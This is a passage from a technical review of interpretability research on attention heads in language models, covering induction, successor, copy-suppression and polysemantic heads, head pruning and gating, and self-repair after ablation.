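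A broader test suggests that single heads contribute little to sentence structure. For *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of English sentence transformations, such as active to passive or statement to question. They zeroed each head and each MLP block in turn and measured how far the probability of the correct token fell. MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%, and no single head was a bottleneck for any transformation. The correct token had almost no probability before layer 20, and 38% of the effect came from layers 24 to 32. The ablated model was probably Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues don't name it, but it has 32 layers and they refer to "an 8B model". They also used Llama 3 8B for fine-tuning, and Pythia-410M to follow how structure emerges in training.

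The 65/35 split is a rough estimate. Zero ablation may have inflated the MLPs' share by removing signals unrelated to grammar, and removing one head at a time understates the contribution of heads that can replace each other. But the result is still evidence against the idea that a single head performs most of each transformation.

### Rare-word heads

The nearest thing to a rare-word head in GPT-2 small is a group of heads that attend disproportionately to proper nouns, which are often rare. Vig and Belinkov found that the five heads that did this most strongly were all in the last three layers, whereas the rare-word head in translation encoders was in the first layer. They did not test whether word frequency explains this pattern. Kissane and colleagues list no rare-word head among the notable heads of the same model, but they examined the heads' outputs and could easily miss a role defined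 only by which tokens a head attends to.

### Induction heads

The best-known head role in decoder-only models is the induction head, which depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions "Mia Lopez" and later reaches "Mia" again. At "Lopez", the previous-token head records that the preceding token was "Mia". At the second "Mia", the induction head attends to "Lopez" because it followed an earlier "Mia", and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues first described this mechanism in small models without MLPs.

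Researchers can test the induction head's two functions separately. Ren and colleagues call them prefix matching, which the QK circuit performs, and copying, which the OV circuit performs. A common test of prefix matching uses a repeated sequence of random tokens, so the model can't rely on meaning or grammar. The head's induction score is its average attention to the token it should copy.

Induction heads reappear in large models, but the evidence from the two studies below is less direct about how much large models depend on them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied models of up to 13 billion parameters. They found that induction heads appear in training at about the same time as a sharp improvement in in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones. They had strong causal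 evidence that the heads produce this ability in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence in large models. Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that in the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B, the induction heads overlap with the heads that matter most for in-context learning.

Models have many induction heads, which don't all behave the same way. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that one of them responds mostly to longer matches. Its induction score was below 0.3 when only one token repeated and above 0.7 when two or more did, while the other head scored 0.7 with only one. They also edited real passages containing a long match, changing an earlier token so that only one token still matched. The first head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head still scored 0.43.

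### Name movers and copy suppression

The Name Movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small also attend to an earlier token and copy it, but other heads supply a signal indicating which name to avoid. They showed that this signal depends partly on the position of the repeated name, but did not work out how the model represents that position. Kissane and colleagues found that the positional part depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

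They tested this by patching in activations from very different sentences at the second mention of the repeated name. These sentences had new names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. Name Movers may be a general type of head, but the route that directs them in this circuit depends on a detail of the prompt template.

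*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one of GPT-2 small's Negative Name Movers as part of a more general mechanism. If earlier layers favour a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and reduces the token's logit. This makes the model less likely to repeat a word just because it is nearby. The mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over ordinary text, which is unusually high for a description of a single head. The result covers one head in a model of about 0.1 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish how common such heads are in large models.

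### Successor heads

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such heads by passing tokens through part of the model on their own. For an input token $t$, they computed

$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E t)$$

where $W_E$ converts the token into a vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP, and $W_U$ converts the head's output into logits. The head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. To count as a successor head, it must pass on more than half of a list of numbers, number words, days, months and letters. This is a fairly lenient test, since "Tuesday" has to beat only the other days and not the rest of the vocabulary.

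Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, they found that the input to one of these heads represents a token's place in a sequence partly by the last digit of its position, so "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. A simple classifier trained only on numerals found the right last digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences, such as months and letters.

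They could also split a token's representation into its position and its type of sequence, then recombine the parts. The position from "VI" and the sequence from "January" gave "June", although no Roman numerals were in the training data for the split. The successor head did not always increment these artificial representations correctly. Gould and colleagues suggest that the part they treated as position also contains some information about the type of sequence, which affects the head's output. They also found that successor heads help models predict the next item in natural text, for example in numbered lists. (These heads also have other functions.)

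### Labelling every head

Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, whereas the studies discussed so far began with a role or a task and looked for heads that fit. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the layer's attention output as a sum of a few features, each ideally with one meaning. For example, a feature might be active when "board" should come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text. For each head, they found the ten features most closely tied to it, read texts that activate those features and looked for a common theme.

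Early heads mostly dealt with single words and pairs of words. Heads in the middle layers had more abstract themes, such as giving reasons, and the last layer returned mainly to grammatical adjustments. Some labels were specific, such as official titles or phrases like "either A or B". The inspection also found several known types, including previous-token and successor heads, but only two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6. All ten features seemed closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads.

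Kissane and colleagues call the method a rough heuristic. Ten features are a small sample, so a head that appears to have one role may have other, less prominent ones. Looking at one head at a time also misses behaviour that several heads produce together. The labels depend on human judgement, and the method does not explain why a head attends where it does.

Reading thousands of heads by hand would be impractical. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, work from the weights alone. Their method, MAPS, computes a table of scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary:

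$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

This is the successor calculation without the first MLP. The column for "France" shows how strongly the head would promote each possible next token if it attended to "France". Elhelo and Geva test whether a head maps countries to capitals by checking how often the capital is among the highest-scoring tokens in the country's column. They use the top 25 tokens for most relations in Llama 3.1 and the top 10 in models with smaller vocabularies. A head counts if it succeeds for 15% of the pairs, such as 6 countries out of 40.

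They applied this to 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. To check the scores against the heads' actual behaviour, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and examined each head's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between scores and outputs was 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. It was 0.95 for copying names, which is the output half of a Name Mover's role. The method was less reliable for some other relations, such as mapping a word to its last letter, where the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the context.

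Elhelo and Geva also removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads. The accuracies below are for one of their models.

| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
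| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads left accuracy on other tasks at about 0.9. Removing the heads for comparatives had a less specific effect, lowering accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. Because these tests could remove up to 150 heads, or 250 in Llama 3.1 70B, they show that a group of heads matters for a relation, but not that each head in the group does.

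MAPS can also suggest roles that nobody specified in advance. Elhelo and Geva selected the tokens on which each head has the largest effect and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern. This gave descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Human judges found the descriptions reasonably good. But because MAPS uses only the OV circuit, it can't identify a previous-token head, which is defined by where it attends, or distinguish an induction head from other heads that copy.

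### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried to explain how individual heads in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, help it choose the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the correct answer. Activation patching and related methods worked at this size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer. The set included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it.

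Lieberum and colleagues could find the important heads in a 70-billion-parameter model and describe what they do on one task, but explaining how these heads recognise the correct letter was harder. They found that the queries and keys partly encode an item's place in a list, such as "second option". This explained the heads' behaviour well on ordinary questions labelled A to D, but explained only part of it when they replaced the labels with random letters.

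For each role, the table lists the largest model in these studies, but the most detailed evidence often comes from a much smaller one.

| Role | Largest model tested | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Llama 2 (at least 7B) | Importance across several kinds of text |
| Grammatical relations | InternLM2-1.8B | OV circuit; no removal test |
| Word order | Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B | Activation patching, with small effects |
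| Rare words | None | None |
| Induction | OPT-66B | Overlap with heads important for in-context learning; causal tests in small models |
| Name mover | GPT-2 small; Llama 3.1 70B for name copying alone | Path patching and ablation; weights compared with outputs |
| Copy suppression | GPT-2 small | Weights and ablation of one head |
| Successor | A 12B model | OV circuit, plus detailed study of one head in Pythia-1.4B |
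| Relations inferred from weights | Llama 3.1 70B | Weights, comparison with outputs and removal of groups |
| Correct letter | Chinchilla 70B | Activation patching; partial account of the mechanism |

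## Can most heads be removed, and do the rest keep fixed roles?

On many tests, a large language model can do without more than half of its heads. It is less clear that the remaining heads have fixed roles, because repeated runs of the same experiment often keep different heads. Ablation also doesn't reliably show which heads matter, since later parts of a model can make up for a missing head.

### Pruning OPT-66B

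In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) ran an early head-removal test on a very large model, OPT-66B, which has 4,608 heads in 64 layers. They ranked the heads with the sensitivity score that Michel and colleagues had used, then removed the lowest-ranked heads 10% at a time without retraining. Average accuracy over 14 datasets, mostly commonsense and reading questions, barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. In much smaller models, Michel and colleagues could remove only 20% to 40% of the heads before performance dropped noticeably.

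A smaller share of the MLPs than of the heads could be removed before accuracy fell. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy stayed fairly steady until about 20% of the MLPs were removed, but with examples it began to fall sharply after 10%. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLPs together lowered average accuracy without examples by 5 percentage points.

The 70% figure needs some caution. Many of the datasets offer only two possible answers, so a badly damaged model can still score 50% by guessing. On two datasets, accuracy without examples rose when 70% of the heads were removed. Bansal and colleagues also ranked the heads separately for each task, so they did not remove the same 70% every time. The rankings overlapped a good deal. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, a reading task, included 71% of the top 30% for COPA, a test of cause and effect, where chance would give 30%. But accuracy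 on COPA fell sharply when they used ReCoRD's ranking to remove 70% of the heads, so the heads outside the overlap mattered too.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that models like OPT-66B may be undertrained. If so, later models, which typically train on far more text for their size, may have fewer heads that can be removed with little loss in performance.

### Causal head gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest modern counterpart of the 2019 pruning experiment. Like Voita and colleagues, Nam and colleagues put a gate on every head, but they freeze the model's weights so that no head can acquire a new function while the gates train. They also fit the gates twice, once with pressure to open and once with pressure to close. With only one fit, an open gate would be ambiguous, because the task might need the head or nothing might be pushing the gate closed.

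With gates $G_h$ between 0 and 1, training minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the correct text $y$ after a prompt $x$. The second uses $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the sigmoid function, which grows as a gate opens. Nam and colleagues limit its size so that the first term dominates. They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then run two more fits from that starting point. The fit with a positive $\lambda$ rewards open gates and gives the values $G^+$, and the fit with a negative $\lambda$ rewards closed gates and gives $G^-$.

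A head that helps with the task stays open in both fits, and a head that harms performance stays closed in both. If a head makes no difference, its gate follows the pressure. Each head therefore gets three scores:

$$\text{facilitating} = G^-, \qquad \text{interfering} = 1 - G^+, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = G^+(1 - G^-)$$

Here are three invented heads, one of each kind:

| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating | Interfering | Irrelevant |
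|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.96** | 0.04 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | **0.94** |

To check each score, Nam and colleagues switched heads off in order of that score. Removing the heads with the highest facilitating scores made the correct text less likely, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made the correct text more likely.

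### Ten fits of the same model

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each model and task. On a set of syntax problems, 63% of heads were irrelevant (a score of at least 0.5) and 26% were facilitating, averaged over models and seeds. Results for commonsense questions were almost the same. On mathematics, 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating.

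The averages conceal how much the selection changed from seed to seed. The table gives percentages of all heads.

| Task | Role | 1B | 3B | 3B Instruct | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Facilitating in all ten fits | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| | Facilitating in at least one | 72.1 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| | Interfering in at least one | 57.2 | 51.3 | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Commonsense | Facilitating in all ten fits | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 18.7 |
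| | Facilitating in at least one | 56.6 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| | Interfering in at least one | 41.0 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | Facilitating in all ten fits | 38.3 | 24.6 | 18.3 | 25.3 |
| | Facilitating in at least one | 81.1 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| | Interfering in at least one | 26.0 | 13.8 | 47.2 | 21.2 |

The figures in the first two rows are much closer to what we would see if every fit had kept a random 26% of heads for syntax than if every fit had kept the same heads. With random selection, about 95% of heads would be facilitating at least once and practically none in all ten fits. With the same heads each time, both figures would be about 26%.

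The results for mathematics were far more consistent. Nam and colleagues think solving a problem in several steps needs more of the model. Answer length may also contribute. The loss covers every token of a worked solution, so the regularization on the gates may have less effect than it does with a short answer.

### Changing roles or interchangeable heads?

Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, but the same figures could also arise if every head had a fixed role and many had substitutes. In the invented model with two parallel gender heads, pressure to close gates would remove one, and small differences between seeds could determine which. Over ten seeds, each head would be labelled facilitating in some fits and irrelevant in others, even though neither head's function would change.

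There is good evidence that other heads can substitute for those removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and measured how much better each model predicted the second copy of a random sequence than the first. Removing the five heads reduced this advantage by between 3.6% and 63.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 connected heads, out of 1,024, reduced it by 97.1%, while removing the same number of heads from outside the group reduced it by only 2.9%. Many heads can apparently contribute to induction, so losing the strongest five need not impair it severely.

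Simple substitution can't explain everything in the gating results, though, because it might make a spare gender head useless but shouldn't make it harmful. In the 8B model, 68.5% of heads facilitated syntax in at least one fit and 59.2% interfered with it in at least one. These add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of heads must have done both. In the other models, this minimum is between 19% and 29%.

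Even so, a head can change from helpful to harmful without changing what it does. A copy-suppression head, for example, helps if earlier layers predict a wrong word too strongly, but does harm if they only weakly favour the right one. Closing the gates on other heads could change which of these happens. Because the weights are frozen, each head's QK and OV circuits are also identical in every fit, and only its input can differ. The experiment therefore shows that a head's value to a task depends on the other heads, but not that its function does. Testing that would require comparing what the same head reads and writes in different fits, which Nam and colleagues did not do.

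To check whether heads with known functions get high scores, they used causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching, to find heads in the 3B Instruct model that infer a task from examples and heads that follow abstract patterns such as "ABA". These heads had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. However, the comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, so it shows that these heads belong to at least one set that can perform the task, but doesn't show that the model always needs them.

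Nam and colleagues also trained gates to preserve a model's ability to infer a task from examples while disrupting its ability to follow a written instruction. They trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth. When the sixth was forming plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. Gates trained to do the opposite eliminated learning from examples but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%. The two abilities seem to depend on partly separate heads, with the amount of overlap varying by task.

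### Five heads for mathematics

The gating results suggest that mathematics depends on hundreds of heads, but removing just five can do severe damage. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for such heads by switching off many at once. For Llama 3.1 8B, they ran 100 trials, each with about 20 of the 1,024 heads set to zero, and recorded accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. They then estimated each head's effect by solving

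$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M} \lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $M$ is the number of trials, $y$ lists their accuracies, and $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy with no heads removed. The entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off in trial $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head $j$. The last term pushes most of these effects to zero. The method works well if only a few heads matter a lot, and it takes much less compute than testing all 1,024 heads separately.

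The method assumes that the effects of removing different heads add up. This assumption fails when heads can substitute for each other, since removing either gender head alone would do nothing but removing both would do serious damage. The search is therefore likely to favour heads that have no substitute.

Bair and colleagues removed the top five heads in each of six models. The table shows GSM8K accuracy (%), averaged over three runs, and the percentage-point change on a set of four general benchmarks.

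| Model | Intact | Five heads removed | General change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 10.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 24.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 37.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 22.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 22.5 | −0.2 |

One run on Llama 3.1 8B gave a larger drop of 48 points, from 78.5% to 30.1%. Removing five random heads from this model lowered its score by only about 6 points. Mean ablation of the selected heads lowered the score nearly as much as zero ablation did.

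The general losses were small partly because Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads from the main results. The search sometimes returned these heads, mostly in the first two layers, and removing them damages many tasks at once. Removing one from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average score on mathematics by 81 points and on the general benchmarks by 38. Still, it is striking that removing the remaining heads damaged one task so much and others so little.

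These results are compatible with those from causal head gating. A gate can stay open for a head with a small effect, whereas Bair and colleagues looked for the few heads with the largest effects. Performance was also poor when they kept the selected heads but removed most of the others. The five heads are necessary for normal performance, but they depend on many others.

### Arithmetic or something else the test needs?

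We can't tell from a lower GSM8K score what the removed heads did. The model must read a word problem, plan several steps, calculate and write a long answer, and failure at any of these would lower the score.

In Llama 3.1 8B, there is fairly good evidence that some of the heads help with calculation. Removing the heads selected on GSM8K also lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a dataset of plain calculations, from 85.3% to 25.1%. Two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, accounted for most of the drop in GSM8K accuracy, and the search found both again when Bair and colleagues ran it on Arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that the layer-16 head tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the layer-15 head to the second. These two heads may only fetch the numbers, while other components do the addition.

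In Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, removing the five GSM8K heads cut the GSM8K score by more than two thirds but lowered accuracy on Arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%. A separate search on Arithmetic returned five other heads. The GSM8K heads in this model are probably not responsible for basic calculation.

Bair and colleagues found a clearer case of a head that helps with a test's format. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing one head from the first layer lowered accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 60.4% to 24.5%, about the level of guessing. The same head was just as important for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but removing it hardly affected GSM8K or most other benchmarks. Since MMLU and WMDP both ask the model to pick from lettered options, the head more likely helps with that format than stores academic knowledge, as the MMLU result alone might have suggested.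 They found a similar head in the 1B model but none in the 8B model.

### Self-repair

When a head is removed, later components may change their output and partly restore the answer, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose the gender head itself adds 2.5 to the logit difference (its direct effect), but ablating its gender information lowers the difference by only 1.0 (its total effect). Self-repair accounts for the other 1.5.

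The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an early example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's attention output made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

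Some of this compensation came from other attention layers, as the name "Hydra effect" suggests. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer but lowered it less after the ablation. In the later layers, the MLPs accounted for most of the response. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

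Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. In several model families, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely across tokens. After the same head was removed, later components might restore almost none of its effect on one token and more than its full effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction there.

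Part of the repair comes from the model's final normalisation and would happen even if no other head or MLP responded. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the number as only a rough guide. Zero ablation can make this artefact especially large, which is another reason to prefer other methods.

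Rushing and Nanda do not think self-repair invalidates the search for circuits, because the search mainly has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair won't hide them, though heads near the threshold are more likely to be misclassified. Their impression was that previous-token and induction heads do not benefit from self-repair, so it may not affect all roles equally.

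### Is there less self-repair in larger models?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on completing sentences about Mary and John. They removed the heads that support the correct name and divided the models' response into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and the effect of normalisation. To make the models comparable, they looked at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference.

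The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38. Most of the contrast comes from copy suppression. In the intact small model, two suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, so there was a lot of suppression to release once the signal they respond to was gone. In the large model, suppression heads lowered it by only 0.2.

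In the large model, other heads still partly compensated for the ones removed. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.85 to the logit difference, but it fell by only 0.58. When they also kept the main backup heads from changing their output, it fell by 0.88.

This suggests that ablation may be less misleading in larger models, but the evidence comes from one artificial task. In the same experiment, the model with 6.9 billion parameters recovered about a third of its loss. McGrath and colleagues reported 70% for a model of similar size, but they used a different task and removed whole layers, so the amount of self-repair probably depends on more than size.

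### Backup parts or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute self-repair to some components, which they call counterweights, that always push against a signal. They argue that removing the signal removes this push and that nothing new switches on, although the term "self-repair" suggests that the model detects damage and activates a spare part.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' signal gradually, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to its value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right answer. If it were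 a spare part, it should do little until the signal had fallen below some level. A counterweight should respond in proportion throughout:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the response at two values in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the Mary-and-John task followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

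The results fit well with the release of copy suppression in small Pythia models and with the late MLPs in Chinchilla. They are weaker evidence for a general theory, because the four larger models were tested on only one task, most of the components were parts of MLPs rather than whole heads, and Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth.

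This kind of opposition seems common in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction also grew. Ablating a layer would therefore also remove some of the opposition to it. But they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first saw backup heads, so it can't account for all self-repair.

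How to interpret an ablation depends on which explanation is right. Suppose again that the gender head adds 2.5 and that removing it causes a drop of only 1.0. If a spare head supplies the other 1.5 after the ablation, the ablation understates what the gender head does in the intact model. But if a counterweight was already subtracting 1.5 in response to the gender head, the two together added only 1.0, so the ablation correctly measures the difference the gender head makes, and the head's direct effect of 2.5 overstates it.

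## Does one head do one job?

Researchers usually name a head after the task on which they studied it, but the name may cover only part of what the head does in ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across the full range of text.

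HeadVis is a tool for browsing heads. It shows the passages in which a head attends most strongly, and it splits each attention score into contributions from features. These are directions in the residual stream that a network similar to a sparse autoencoder has learned to pick out. If the residual stream is roughly a sum of features at both positions, with directions $d$ and strengths $f$ and $g$, the score before scaling becomes

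$$x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; d_a^T W_Q^T W_K d_b$$

The largest terms show which pairs of features account for the head's attention. HeadVis does the same for the OV circuit, pairing features at the source token with the features the head writes.

### Induction on rhymes

In Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often match the current token to an earlier copy of itself, but those in the middle layers match more loosely. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. In the strongest pair of features, the query feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit still copies literally, raising the logit of a line break as in an ordinary induction head.

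Other heads match words across languages, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. The usual induction score misses these matches because it counts only repeated tokens. Each of these heads may still have one job, but "finds an earlier copy of the current token" describes it too narrowly.

### A head with three jobs

Anthropic had studied one early-layer head because it helps the model keep track of line width. The head attends from one line break to the previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the line's length. In ordinary text, it also attends from the second token to the first in years from 1000 to 1999, which Haiku's tokenizer splits in two, such as "1" and "776". It attends between the pieces of long words too, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

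A head that performs several unrelated functions is polysemantic. Although this head acts on three kinds of token pair, it may have only one function, since it might represent all three in the same way. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs where it wrote most strongly. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The years, word pieces and line breaks formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

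This makes them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat the method as a source of hypotheses, because vectors can differ along directions that don't affect attention. A stronger test, which nobody has yet done for the line-width head, would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original.

Even in this clean case, the description of one behaviour was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This cut-off was not apparent from the attention patterns or the features, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it.

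### Other polysemantic heads

Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also do other work. Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and studied the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. Where this made the prediction worse, they sorted the case by simple rules:

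| Behaviour | When it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The correct token is the successor of one of the five most-attended tokens | "14- and" → "15" |
| Acronym | The acronym's last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token | "Microsoft Test Manager (" → "MT" |
| Greater-than | The correct token comes later in a sequence than a highly attended token, but is not a successor | "first" → "third" |
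| Copying | The correct token has already occurred and is among the five most-attended | A repeated word |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit, and 28.7% fitted none of the categories. Acronyms, greater-than and copying together made up the remaining third or so. Acronyms are clearly a different job from succession, but the greater-than cases may be a less precise form of it, because the head's OV circuit generally favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones.

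Kissane and colleagues inspected the heads in GPT-2 small and estimate that about 90% of them do at least two tasks. They confirmed this by ablation for one head in layer 10. In one test, the model had to repeat a digit, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". In the other, it had to continue the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. Removing this head hurt performance on both tests more than removing any other head in the layer. The 90% figure is much less certain than this result because it rests on a rough inspection.

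Polysemantic heads make ablation harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng note that removing such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so ablation shows that the head is important but not which function it serves. If someone disabled the successor head in Pythia-1.4B to see how the model counts, they would also disrupt its handling of acronyms. Kadem and Zheng add that the problem appears to get worse as models grow. This is plausible, but testing it would mean counting polysemantic heads in the same way in models of several sizes.

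### One general job or many similar ones?

Another head in Haiku 3.5 seems to have a broader role than answering multiple-choice questions. On those questions, it attends to the correct answer and copies its label, much like the "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, but none of the passages in which it attends most strongly are multiple-choice questions. Principal component analysis didn't reveal distinct roles, because the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

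Luger and colleagues compared features across a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head's OV circuit copied content from the attended token, and its QK circuit matched a token the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce relevant content. However, each setting activated different features, so the head might be doing many separate jobs that happen to follow the same pattern.

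To test this, they multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content. These features are almost at right angles to each other in the residual stream, so the key matrix brings them together. This is what one would expect if the head had a single general function. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

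The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, helping the model repeat something from the context by identifying what it is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. "Attends to relevant content" could fit almost anything a head does, so it is hard to think of a counterexample.

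### Finding the odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and sports teams. It attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues suspected that it tends not to attend between members of the same set. They tested this with 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, when one of them is foreign. The country's name attended most to the foreign city in 98% of the sentences, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

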